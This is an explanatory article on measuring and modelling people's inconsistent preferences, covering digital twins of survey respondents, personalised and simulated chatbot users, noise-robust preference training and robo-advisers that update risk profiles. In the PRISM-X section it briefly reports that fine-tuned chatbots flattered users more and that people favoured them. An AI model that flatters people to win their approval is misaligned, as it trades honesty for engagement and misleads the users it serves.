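Researchers now commonly use people's repeated answers to judge language models that imitate a specific person, often called digital twins. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and reactions to classic psychology experiments. They gave most of each person's answers to a language model and had it predict the rest. Two weeks after the third round of questions, participants answered 88 of the questions again.

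The twins' accuracy was 71.72%, about 88% of the participants' own consistency on the retest, which was 81.72%. That ratio is high partly because Toubia and colleagues give partial credit for near misses. For example, a prediction of 6 when the person answered 5 on a 7-point scale scores 83%. Under this rule, random answers score 59.17%, or 72% of the participants' consistency. The twins' accuracy was a little over halfway between the score for random answers and the participants' consistency.

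*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used interviews to predict people's survey answers. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took it again two weeks later. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, then had a language model predict the remaining answers. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the person's answer exactly.

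| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by retest consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Person's demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Person's interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, with a model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| Person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

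The ratios in the table come from dividing the averages, and they are higher than the ones people usually quote. The original 2024 version of the paper reported 85%. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites 83% for interviews and 86% for interviews with surveys. The current version of the 2024 paper replaces GPT-4o with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 in its main results, so anyone quoting a ratio should say which version it came from.

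Since people agreed with themselves 79.5% of the time, the true ceiling is probably between 79.5% and 89%. An accuracy of 72.8% is therefore somewhere between 82% and 92% of the best possible. Park and colleagues also report correlations that they correct for random error, which avoids this problem because a perfect model would score 1. For survey questions with ordered answers, the corrected correlation was 0.74. This is a good result, and it leaves some real differences between people unexplained. (Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind.)

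The same method failed on economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants' own retest error was 0.21, so the model did not capture stable differences between individuals. This suggests that an adviser may struggle to infer Ruth's financial choices from a long conversation about her life.

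### Predicting the average and predicting the person

A model can score well without knowing anything about the individual. If most people answer 4, 5 or 6 on a 7-point scale, predicting 5 for everybody will usually be close. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the personal information adds by inviting the Twin-2K-500 participants to take part in 19 new studies and comparing 1,784 of them with their twins.

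| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation between twins' and people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The correlation in the last column is more informative because Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for one question at a time, so knowing that a question usually gets high answers doesn't help. Personal information raised this correlation, but only to 0.20. At that level, when two people are compared, the person whose twin gave the higher answer also gave the higher answer themselves about 56% of the time.

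Random error could in principle explain such a low correlation. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this with the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500, by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = question's average + person's general tendency + person's view on this question + noise

Somebody who gives high ratings to everything has a high general tendency. If she also likes jazz more than you would expect from her other ratings, that difference counts as a view on a particular question. After subtracting the question averages, Ahn and colleagues estimated that general tendencies made up 6.4% of the remaining variance, views on particular questions 54.8%, and noise 38.8%. A model could therefore explain up to 61.2% of the variance, and the twins explained 5.28%.

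By this measure the twins reached about 9% of the ceiling, compared with 88% on the ratio that Toubia and colleagues reported for the same dataset. Squaring does make the new figure look worse. In terms of correlation, the twins scored 0.23 when the maximum was 0.78, or about 29%. Even so, most of what they missed was stable over the roughly four weeks between answers. (Participants saw the same wording both times, so "stable" here doesn't mean that their answers would survive a different one.)

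People's own earlier answers to particular questions recovered 58% of their views on those questions, and the twins recovered about 10%. If the adviser wants to know how Ruth feels about a particular kind of fund, her answer to one direct question last month is probably more useful than hundreds of her answers about other things.

The twins also failed to use some of the information they had. A simple statistical model, fitted to the same records and to other participants' answers to each question, explained 15.35% of the variance. The comparison slightly favours the statistical model, because the language model had no access to anyone's answers to the question it was predicting. But fine-tuning the language model on people's answers didn't help. In Twin-2K-500, the variance it explained through views on particular questions fell from 5.67 points to 0.52. In the 19 newer studies, fine-tuning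 brought the spread of the twins' answers much closer to that of human answers but made the twins worse at telling individuals apart.

Changing the language model doesn't solve the problem. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested several models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. Their accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most of the correlations across people were below 0.30 and, on about half the tasks, no better than chance. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about who differed from the average. It notes that a company can correct a model's average error by collecting some human answers, but this won't supply the information about individuals that the predictions lack.

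In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting each question's average answer for everyone beat the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, whose best prompted model beat the most common answer by 13.5 points. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. In Twin-2K-500, what the twins captured of people's particular views explained 13.4% of the variance on ten questions about government policies, but only 0.4% on 29 others. The General Social Survey contains many questions about political and social attitudes, which are related to each other and to things people mention in interviews. Kinzinger and Hartmann also had more success with a German household survey that holds over 900 answers per person, where their best model reached a correlation of 0.59 on questions they had held back. So a model can often infer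 a person's view on one policy from her views on others, but it has much less relevant information when a question is unlike anything she has answered.

A company can check which situation it is in by asking a few hundred customers the same 20 questions twice, some weeks apart. It can then predict the second answers from the average answer, from its model, and from each customer's own first answer. If the model barely beats the average while the first answers do much better, the customers have stable preferences that the model is missing. If the first answers don't beat the average either, a better model is unlikely to help much.

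### The same people two years later

The PRISM-X experiment tested whether its 530 returning participants liked using a model that had learned their preferences, which surveys don't measure. Each person held four conversations on different subjects, talking to four models side by side without knowing which was which. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned one model on everybody's earlier ratings and another with an added embedding for the individual. The third was the unmodified Llama model, and the fourth received a text profile of the person in its prompt.

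| Model | Chosen as best after its first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the unmodified model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – |
| Text profile | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Most of the benefit came from fine-tuning on human ratings of any kind. Individual fine-tuning scored a statistically significant 1.46 points higher than pooled fine-tuning, but the two did not differ significantly in rankings or prices. When people chose one of these two models after the first reply, they chose the individual one 53% of the time.

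Length explains some of these results. The fine-tuned models wrote longer replies, and each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds that people would choose it by 1.57. After adjusting for length, individual fine-tuning still beat the unmodified model, but text profiles no longer did worse in people's choices and rankings. The fine-tuned models also flattered people more and acted more like friends, and people favoured both. The poor result for text profiles may not apply to commercial chatbots, because the models in the experiment were small and the prompts were simple.

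It isn't clear why individual fine-tuning added so little. People may mostly want the same things from a chatbot. The original ratings, with the inconsistencies described earlier, may have been too noisy or too few to reveal individual tastes. Or those tastes may have changed in two years. Kirk and colleagues could have tested the last explanation by training another model on fresh ratings from the same people.

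When participants reread the short statements they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that their statement still represented their preferences. This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because it's easy to agree with a reasonable paragraph you know you wrote. In Wu's experiment, people seldom objected even when the page attributed to them a choice they hadn't made.

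The participants' edits also suggest more change than the 92% figure does. When Kirk and colleagues invited them to revise the statement, 248 of the 530 did. Only 42 people had not endorsed their old statement, so at least 206 said it still represented them and then changed it. Some corrected only spelling or wording, while others softened or removed a rule. A stricter test would have people write a new statement before seeing the old one.

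Different ways of measuring preferences in the same session didn't always agree either. Ratings and prices identified the same favourite model 72.3% of the time. People's behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first and how much they wrote to it, matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A company that learns from engagement alone could therefore personalise its chatbot towards a model the customer wouldn't choose.

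### Simulated users

Developers often test personalised models on simulated users because real ones are expensive. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, values and statement about AI. It ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

| Compared with the person's ranking | Same favourite | Agreement on the whole order (Kendall's tau) |
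|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| Simulated user reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| Simulated user holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Chance | 25% | 0 |

On average, the simulated users ranked the four models much as people did. Those that held their own conversations produced the same overall order, and those that read real conversations swapped only the top two. A developer could use them to drop a clearly inferior model, but the swap reversed the small advantage of individual fine-tuning, the difference a personalisation team most wants to measure. The simulated users also strongly favoured whichever model came first. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last model best 7.2% of the time, although the order was random.

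The 68.8% figure comes from comparing the ratings and rankings each person gave to the same conversations in one sitting, not from a retest. The single sitting probably makes people look more consistent than they would be a week later. Using two formats probably lowers the figure, since ratings can tie and rankings can't. A model that knew each person's usual favourite could score above 68.8%, so the figure isn't a maximum.

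These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 29 points. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues describe their simulation method as relatively naive. A developer using newer simulated users should first have real customers rank the same conversations twice, on different days, and then check how often the simulated users pick each customer's favourite.

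## Fitting and updating a model on unstable answers

Once a company has some idea why a customer's answers vary, it can choose how to fit her profile. Each of the usual remedies suits one cause, and most do harm when the cause is different.

| Cause | Remedy | Result if the cause is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Repeat the question and take the majority answer | If the wording steers her, repetition makes the steered answer look more certain |
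| Slips at a known rate | Correct the training formula for that rate | If she finds the choice close, the correction makes her look sure |
| No opinion | Accept "no preference" as an answer | If she is only in a hurry, the company loses real preferences |
| Circumstances she cares about | Add them to the model | If the variation is random, the model fits patterns to noise |
| Preference change | Give recent answers more weight | If nothing has changed, the company discards good data |

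### Repeating the question

Suppose Ruth picks fund A 80% of the time. A single answer then matches her usual choice 80% of the time, and the majority of three independent answers matches it 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. With five answers, this rises to 94%. The company can get the same 90% with an average of 2.3 questions if it asks twice and asks a third time only when the first two answers differ, which happens 32% of the time.

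Repetition helps much less with close choices. If Ruth picks A only 60% of the time, the chance that most of her answers are A is 65% with three answers and 68% with five, and she would have to answer about 40 times to reach 90%. However, a wrong choice between two options that she values almost equally does her little harm. The company should repeat only questions where the choice is fairly clear and has large consequences.

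These figures depend on the errors being independent. Ruth's mood and any misreading of the question affect all three answers she gives in one sitting, and she may remember what she said. If there is a 50% chance that she repeats her first answer from memory, three answers give 85% instead of 90%.

Repeating a question in the same biased wording increases the effect of the bias. In the earlier example, Ruth accepts a fund 90% of the time when it "made money in eight years" and 30% of the time when it "lost money in two". If the company takes the majority of five answers, she accepts it 99% of the time under the favourable wording and 16% under the unfavourable one. The gap between the wordings grows from 60 percentage points to 83, and each result looks more trustworthy than a single answer. The company should therefore spread its repetitions over several wordings and compare the results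 before combining them.

A majority vote also fails when someone changes their mind. If Ruth said yes three times in spring and no twice in autumn, the majority answer is still yes.

### Rating films again

Recommender researchers tried repetition on film ratings in 2009. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009), in *Rate it again*, asked people to rate items they had already rated, used the second ratings to clean the data, and reported large gains in accuracy. Their patent application, *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems* (2011), gives the rules. On a five-star scale with a threshold of one star, they work like this:

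- If the two ratings match, the program keeps that rating.
- If they differ by one star, it keeps the one nearer the middle of the scale, so 5 and 4 become 4.
- If they differ by more, as 5 and 2 do, it deletes the rating.

Keeping the milder rating does less damage if it is wrong, because it has less influence on what the system recommends. Nobody will rate every film twice, so the patent application also suggests starting with extreme ratings. People are less consistent in their mild ratings, but a wrong five stars affects recommendations more than a wrong three. The system can also have everyone re-rate a few films, then concentrate on the users who contradict themselves most.

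Keeping the milder rating has a cost that the patent application doesn't discuss. Suppose somebody loves a film and gives it five stars 80% of the time and four stars otherwise, an average of 4.8. The program stores a five only if both ratings are fives, which happens 64% of the time, so the stored rating averages 4.64. Re-rating has made the profile less accurate on average for the films she likes best. Averaging the two ratings would keep the mean at 4.8 and halve the variance. (The patent application allows averaging but prefers to keep a rating that the user actually gave.)

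Jasberg and Sizov (2018), in *Dealing with Uncertainties in User Feedback*, argue that these gains were too small to distinguish from luck, because both error scores could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Their test is probably too strict. If both methods are scored on the same ratings, an erratic rating raises both errors, so much of its effect cancels out when one error is subtracted from the other.

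A better check is to test whether deleting ratings at random would have helped as much. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* (Al Jurdi, Bou Abdo and colleagues, 2021) set out to test this for the whole family of methods. A company should also leave its test ratings uncleaned, because deleting the contradictory ones removes the hardest cases and lowers the measured error even if the recommendations are no better.

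### Correcting for a known error rate

Developers of language models seldom ask anyone the same question twice, so some of them correct for errors mathematically instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every recorded choice has the same known chance ε of being the wrong way round. Let L(A) be the ordinary training loss when the record says that A won, and L(B) the loss when it says that B won. The aim is to find a corrected loss L* that, averaged over the possible slips, equals the loss on the true choice:

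(1 − ε) × L*(A) + ε × L*(B) = L(A)

(1 − ε) × L*(B) + ε × L*(A) = L(B)

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtracting, removes L*(B). What remains is

L*(A) = [(1 − ε) × L(A) − ε × L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

For example, suppose ε = 20% and a model gives A an 80% chance of winning. The ordinary loss is 0.22 if the recorded choice is A and 1.61 if it is B. The corrected losses are −0.24 and 2.07. If the true choice is A, the recorded choice is A 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.22, which equals the ordinary loss for A.

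The effect on a person's profile is easier to see in percentages:

true share = (recorded share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier example, swapping 30% of the labels turned a 90% preference into a recorded 66%. The correction gives (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.90, the original preference. An older method, conservative DPO, adds the ε × L(B) term instead of subtracting it. On the same data it would fit 56%, which makes the person look more indifferent than the uncorrected 66% does.

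Chowdhury and colleagues added errors to a dataset of film reviews and to the Anthropic comparisons, and found that their method performed better than ordinary or conservative DPO. However, it needs more data as errors become more common. Their bound on the estimation error grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate. This factor is 1.7 at 20% and 5 at 40%. Offsetting it would take nearly 3 times as many comparisons at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%, while at 50% the records contain no information.

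The formula also creates a risk of overfitting. In ordinary DPO, the push towards a recorded winner approaches zero as the model becomes confident in it. With the correction, the push never falls below ε / (1 − 2ε) of the maximum in ordinary DPO, which is a third when ε is 20%. If each comparison were answered many times, the pushes in opposite directions would balance, but most datasets contain each comparison only once. A flexible model can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of every recorded winner, including the wrong ones.

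The hardest part is choosing ε. Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by checking predictions on held-out data, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 5% to 20% cover most real annotation. A company that sets ε to the instability it finds in its own retest counts the same inconsistency twice. If Ruth picks A 80% of the time because the funds are close in value, the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for her wavering with a small score gap. Setting ε to 20% as well gives a "true" share of (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 100%, which treats her mild preference for A as a certain one.

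The error rate should cover only slips, such as misreading a question or clicking the wrong button. A company can estimate it from questions with an obvious answer. On the easiest kidney cases described earlier, average instability was about 0.5% to 6%.

A single error rate also fails when mistakes cluster on hard cases, as we'd expect. Suppose half of a company's questions are easy, with a true preference of 95% and a slip rate of 5%. The other half are hard, with a true preference of 60% and a slip rate of 35%. The average slip rate is 20%, so the company applies that rate to every question.

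| Questions | True share | Recorded share | Share after correcting for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90.5% | 117.5% |
| Hard | 60% | 53% | 55% |

A share of 117.5% is impossible, so in practice training pushes the model towards complete certainty on the easy questions. The correction is too small on the hard questions, where it was most needed.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating a separate error rate for each comparison. A comparison with an estimated rate of 50% gets no weight. Above 50%, the model is trained as if the person preferred the answer she rejected. This could work well for a general chatbot, but it is dangerous in a personalised system if the estimates draw on other people's choices, because an unusual taste then looks like an error. The system could push somebody who prefers dense, technical answers towards what the majority prefers.

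Neither version corrects for a wording effect, because both treat errors as reversals that can go either way. If Ruth sees the two descriptions of the fund equally often, she accepts it 60% of the time. Correcting for a 20% error rate raises this to 67%, which is further from her acceptance rate under the unfavourable wording and still below her rate under the favourable one.

### Accepting "no preference"

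Correcting for errors assumes that there was a right answer. When someone has no opinion, it is better to let them say so than to collect a random answer and try to correct it afterwards.

A small change to the Bradley-Terry model makes room for this answer. Let D be the difference in value between A and B for one person, and let k be how large a difference she needs to feel before she commits herself:

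P(picks A) = σ(D − k)

P(picks B) = σ(−D − k)

P(no preference) = 1 − P(picks A) − P(picks B)

With k = 1 and two options of equal value, she says "no preference" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. If A's value is higher by 2, she picks A 73% of the time, says "no preference" 22% of the time and picks B 5% of the time. The company can estimate k for each person from how often she says "no preference". Without k in the model, someone who is reluctant to choose looks as if she values everything equally.

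"No preference" can still mean several things. Ruth may have compared two funds and found them equally good, in which case D is near zero. Or she may not know what a bond fund is, in which case her answer provides no information about D. The form should therefore offer "about equal" and "I don't know enough to say" as separate answers, and the model should learn only from "about equal". When Ruth doesn't know, the adviser can explain the options and ask again, or use a cautious default and record it as one.

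Some people will choose "no preference" to finish faster. A customer who says she has no preference between putting 20% and 90% of her savings in shares has probably stopped reading the questions.

### Adding the circumstances to the model

Ruth may prefer a bond fund for her house deposit and a share fund for her pension. If the model's inputs don't include what the money is for, it would average these choices and treat the difference as noise, even though her attitude to risk never changed.

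Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) built a method for this kind of case in *Context Matters*. Their example is a kitchen robot that may pass over a cold stove but should keep well away from a hot one. The owner values safety equally in both situations, but distance from the stove matters more to safety when the stove is hot.

The robot learns this in two stages. It first shows the owner two scenes and asks about a single feature, such as in which scene the robot better respects the distance from the stove. The owner can also call the scenes equivalent, as she should if the stove is off in both. From these answers, a small neural network learns to rescale the feature to fit the circumstances, producing what the researchers call a calibrated feature. The robot then asks which of two whole scenes she prefers and fits one fixed set of weights to the calibrated features.

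The same idea works for Ruth with a simple formula:

score = expected return − 0.3 × urgency × volatility

The 0.3 represents her dislike of risk and stays fixed. Urgency is 1 for money she needs within two years and 0.2 for money she won't touch for twenty. Suppose a share fund has a return of 6% and a volatility of 18%, and a bond fund has 3% and 5%. For the deposit, the share fund scores 0.6 and the bond fund 1.5. For the pension, they score 4.9 and 2.7. The same dislike of risk therefore explains why she chooses bonds for the deposit and shares for the pension.

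In simulations, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as rival methods to reach the same accuracy. That count excludes a first stage, in which the simulated owner answered 100 questions about how the circumstances affected one feature, or 300 for three features. The rival methods received the same number of preliminary questions. The advantage was smaller when the circumstances affected all three features. The method is useful when a person will teach the system many preferences that depend on the same circumstances, but few customers would answer 100 questions to set up a single portfolio.

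"Equivalent" answers helped only in the first stage, where they showed when a feature had stopped mattering. The researchers therefore gave them ten times the normal weight in that stage. When learning the final weights, the program did better if it discarded these answers and asked another question. Even with them, it sometimes failed to learn that the distance from a cold stove doesn't matter at all.

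Twelve people then taught the system their own preferences in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. They preferred every calibrated version to the uncalibrated one, and their ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers. Only six of the twelve agreed in general on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. Nobody came back on another day, so the study can't show whether the preferences they taught were stable.

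A company could add the wording of the question to the model in the same way, but the wording, unlike the purpose of Ruth's money, should not affect what the adviser recommends. In the extended Bradley-Terry model from earlier, the adviser can include a wording term when it fits the model and set that term to zero when it makes a recommendation. For Ruth's fund, this gives an acceptance rate of 66%. But zero is only the midpoint between the two wordings the company tested, so 66% doesn't necessarily reflect her real view.

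Including too many circumstances will make the model worse. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, so if Ruth has answered 20 questions, some combination will appear to explain each change in her answers. The company can estimate most of these effects from all its customers together, and let the effects vary by customer only for the few circumstances that matter most.

### Giving recent answers more weight

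If a preference has changed, old answers are misleading even when the person gave them carefully. Ordinary training treats them as noise or, if they outnumber the new ones, as the truth. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply the DPO loss for each comparison by

γ^(age of the comparison)

where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95 and one step per month, an answer loses half its weight in about 13.5 months.

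They tested the method on a small language model, Llama 2, with data spread over 100 time steps. In one experiment, the preferences came from one reward model up to a certain step and from a different one afterwards. When the switch came late and nearly all the preferences reversed, the method beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20%. In another experiment, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The method stayed above 60% accuracy, while ordinary training fell to around 55%. When preferences didn't change, the two did equally well.

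These results show that the method works on large, sudden changes, which are probably rare in individuals. In the first experiment, the two methods performed about the same when 70% or fewer of the preferences reversed, and few people reverse 70% of their tastes in a couple of years. In a third experiment, the researchers set γ with a formula that included the date of the change, which a real developer wouldn't know. The researchers did not follow any individual's preferences over time in these experiments.

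Recency weighting does little harm to an estimate based on 10,000 comparisons but a lot to one based on a single user's answers. If Ruth answers once a month and her preference never changes, weighting with γ = 0.95 cannot give a more precise estimate than a plain average of 39 answers, however long she stays. With γ = 0.8 the limit is 9. A company with little data per person should therefore discount old answers slowly unless it has evidence that preferences are changing.

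### How far one answer should move a profile

A fixed discount ignores how sure the adviser already is about Ruth. A better rule keeps track of three quantities: the variance of its current estimate, the variance that her preference gains each month through drift, and the variance of the random error in one answer. The weight on a new answer is then

weight = (estimate variance + drift variance × months) / (estimate variance + drift variance × months + answer variance)

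and the adviser moves its estimate by that fraction of the gap between the new answer and the old estimate. (Engineers know this as a Kalman filter.)

Suppose the adviser estimates Ruth's risk rating at 7 with a variance of 0.5, drift adds 0.1 to that variance each month, and the answer variance is 1. Ruth now answers 5. The last column assumes that the percentage the adviser puts in shares falls linearly from 80% at a rating of 7 to 40% at a rating of 5.

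| Months since the last update | Weight on the new answer | New estimate | Share of her money in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 6.3 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 60% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 5.7 | 53% |

The adviser should therefore treat Ruth's 5 mostly as noise if her two answers came on Monday and Thursday of the same week, but should mostly accept it if they came more than a year apart.

The company can estimate the answer and drift variances from a retest. Two answers a day apart differ only through random error, so their average squared difference is twice the answer variance, or 2 in this example. Two answers a year apart also differ through drift, which raises the average to 2 + 12 × 0.1 = 3.2. If the average squared difference doesn't grow with the time between answers, the drift variance is zero and the adviser should average the answers.

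This rule suits gradual drift but handles sudden changes badly. If Ruth loses her job and answers 3 the day after an update, the rule moves her estimate from 7 to 5.7, which fits neither her old circumstances nor her new ones. But a gap of 4 points is 3.3 times the standard deviation under the model, and would occur by chance about once in 900 updates. The adviser should respond to such an answer by asking what has happened instead of averaging it into the estimate. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, in a 2017 consultation that Alsabah and colleagues describe, proposed that automated advisers resolve inconsistent answers with further questions or a call to the client. If Ruth confirms that she has lost her job, the adviser can raise the estimate variance sharply so that her new answers outweigh her old ones.

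### When to ask an investor again

By the same arithmetic, asking more often always improves the estimate, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Asking Ruth once a year would eventually bring the variance of the estimate after each answer to about 0.65, and asking every month would bring it down to 0.27. The adviser designed by Alsabah and colleagues also learns more each time it asks, but asking takes the investor's time and lets her choose that period's portfolio herself, so her mistakes affect it. They find that the adviser would do better than an investor who always chose for herself, even if choosing took no time, because it corrects for her mistakes.

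Frequent questions can also make the estimate itself worse if the same event distorts everybody's answers. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, model clients who exaggerate their risk aversion after the market disappoints and understate it after the market does well:

reported risk aversion = true risk aversion × e^(−β × average surprise)

The average surprise is the average amount by which monthly returns have exceeded expectations since the last conversation, and β is the client's sensitivity to it. A client with β = 4 and a true risk aversion of 2 would hold 77% in shares under the earlier portfolio formula. If the market then returns 9 points less than expected in one month and the adviser asks her right after, she reports a risk aversion of 2.9 and ends up with 54% in shares. If it asks after three months, and returns in the other two match expectations,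 the average surprise is only −3 points, so she reports 2.3 and holds 68%.

Waiting therefore makes her report less biased, but it also leaves the adviser unaware of changes in her life. In the paper's main illustrations, each month brings a 5% chance of an event that typically almost doubles or halves her risk aversion, and the market has a volatility of 20% a year. Putting these values and β = 4 into the paper's approximate formula gives the average error in the client's risk tolerance:

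| Months between questions | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 12 | 18% |

Asking every four months works best, and asking monthly is about as bad as asking yearly. The best interval gets longer when clients are more sensitive to the market or the market is more volatile, and shorter when personal circumstances change more often. With β = 2, the best interval falls to two or three months.

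Capponi and colleagues cite Wealthfront as an example of this policy. The company allowed one change of risk score a month and encouraged clients who attempted more than three in a year to find another manager. The researchers also warn against letting clients decide when to talk, because clients are most likely to get in touch after extreme returns, when their reports are most distorted.

The four-month figure is less useful than the reasoning behind it, because nobody has measured β for most clients. The model also allows a correction that the paper doesn't pursue. The adviser knows what the market has done, so if it can estimate β, it can divide each report by the expected distortion and ask more often. The paper suggests estimating β from how past investors changed their portfolios after gains and losses. A simpler policy is to treat personal news and market news differently. Ruth should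 be able to report a lost job or a new baby on the day it happens, while the adviser waits a few weeks after a crash before accepting a new risk score.

But calling her report distorted is a judgement. The model treats a rise in risk aversion as real if it happens because the economy has entered a recession, but as a bias if it happens because share prices have just fallen. Ruth might reply that the fall taught her how much she hates losing money. The model can't settle this, because it defines her true risk aversion as whatever remains after removing the effect of recent returns.

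### Assistants that remember

A chatbot with a memory faces the same problem, except that it stores preferences as sentences instead of numbers. If it has saved "prefers short answers" and the user now asks for a long one, it has to decide whether she has changed her mind, wants an exception, or never had a firm preference.

Most of the remedies above still apply if each note also stores the date, the circumstances and her own words. The assistant should keep a note that she has confirmed five times despite one contrary request, but not a note based on a single old remark. When a new statement replaces an old one, the assistant should store the old one and mark it as out of date, so that a person or program can later check whether the change was real.

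Giving a model the dates of people's answers may not be enough to handle changing preferences. Son and colleagues also trained a version of their model with the time step written into each prompt, and it did no better than ordinary training, whereas giving old data less weight did improve results. They used Llama 2, an old, small model, and today's assistants should be much better at reasoning about dates in text. Still, a developer should check that an assistant uses the dates it stores.

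A useful test needs conversations in which the right response differs:

- The user says in January that she is vegetarian, mentions in June that she has started eating fish, and asks for a recipe in July.
- The user says in January that she is vegetarian, asks in June for a steak recipe for her father, and asks for a dinner idea in July.
- The user says in January that she is vegetarian, never mentions food again, and asks for a recipe two years later.

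An assistant that always follows the latest message handles the fish case correctly but wrongly serves her steak. One that never updates avoids that mistake but wrongly leaves out fish. In the last conversation, the best response is probably a vegetarian recipe with a brief question about whether she still avoids meat. Developers should score the three cases separately, because an average would hide which mistake the assistant makes. They should also count how often it asks about preferences, since an assistant could pass every case by always asking, and few people would keep using it.

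## Which preference to serve when answers conflict or the system changes them

Even with a well-fitted model, the adviser must decide which preference to serve when Ruth's answers conflict. Suppose it offers her three funds with ten-year records. Fund A made large gains in eight years and lost money in two. Fund B made smaller gains in nine years and lost money in one. Fund C lost money in four years, and its good years were no better than A's. When the adviser describes the funds by the years in which they made money, eight looks much like nine, and Ruth picks A over B for its larger gains. When it describes them by the years in which they lost money, A has lost twice as often as B, and she picks B. Under both wordings she picks either fund over C.

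Asking her more often would confirm this pattern but would not settle which fund to buy. Economists have proposed several ways to decide, which lead to different advice.

### Correcting the choice judged to be mistaken

When a person's choices conflict, many behavioural economists treat one of them as a mistake. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" (changes in how options appear that steer people without removing any option), ask what the person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They say this respects people because it aims to make them better off by their own judgement. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, using the philosopher Daniel Hausman's name for it, preference purification.

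Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. Ideally, someone would have interviewed the patient and let her reconsider. Since it's too late for that, the doctor fits prospect theory to her answers, removes the distortion of probabilities and the extra weight on losses, and uses the resulting model to choose.

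The correction can reverse a choice. Suppose Ruth refuses a bet with an even chance of gaining £5,000 or losing £3,000, and the fitted model gives losses twice the weight of gains. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 5,000 − 2 × 0.5 × 3,000 = −500 to her. With equal weights it is worth 0.5 × 5,000 − 0.5 × 3,000 = 1,000, so an adviser using the corrected model would accept the bet on her behalf. The same correction would tend to favour fund A. The correction is right only if her dislike of losses is an error and not something she cares about, and an adviser can't tell which from her answers.

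Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Households often fail to pick the cheapest supplier of identical energy, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. If Ruth picked the more expensive of two identical funds, the adviser could correct her with the same confidence. But many inconsistencies can't be judged against an outside standard like this. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is wrong.

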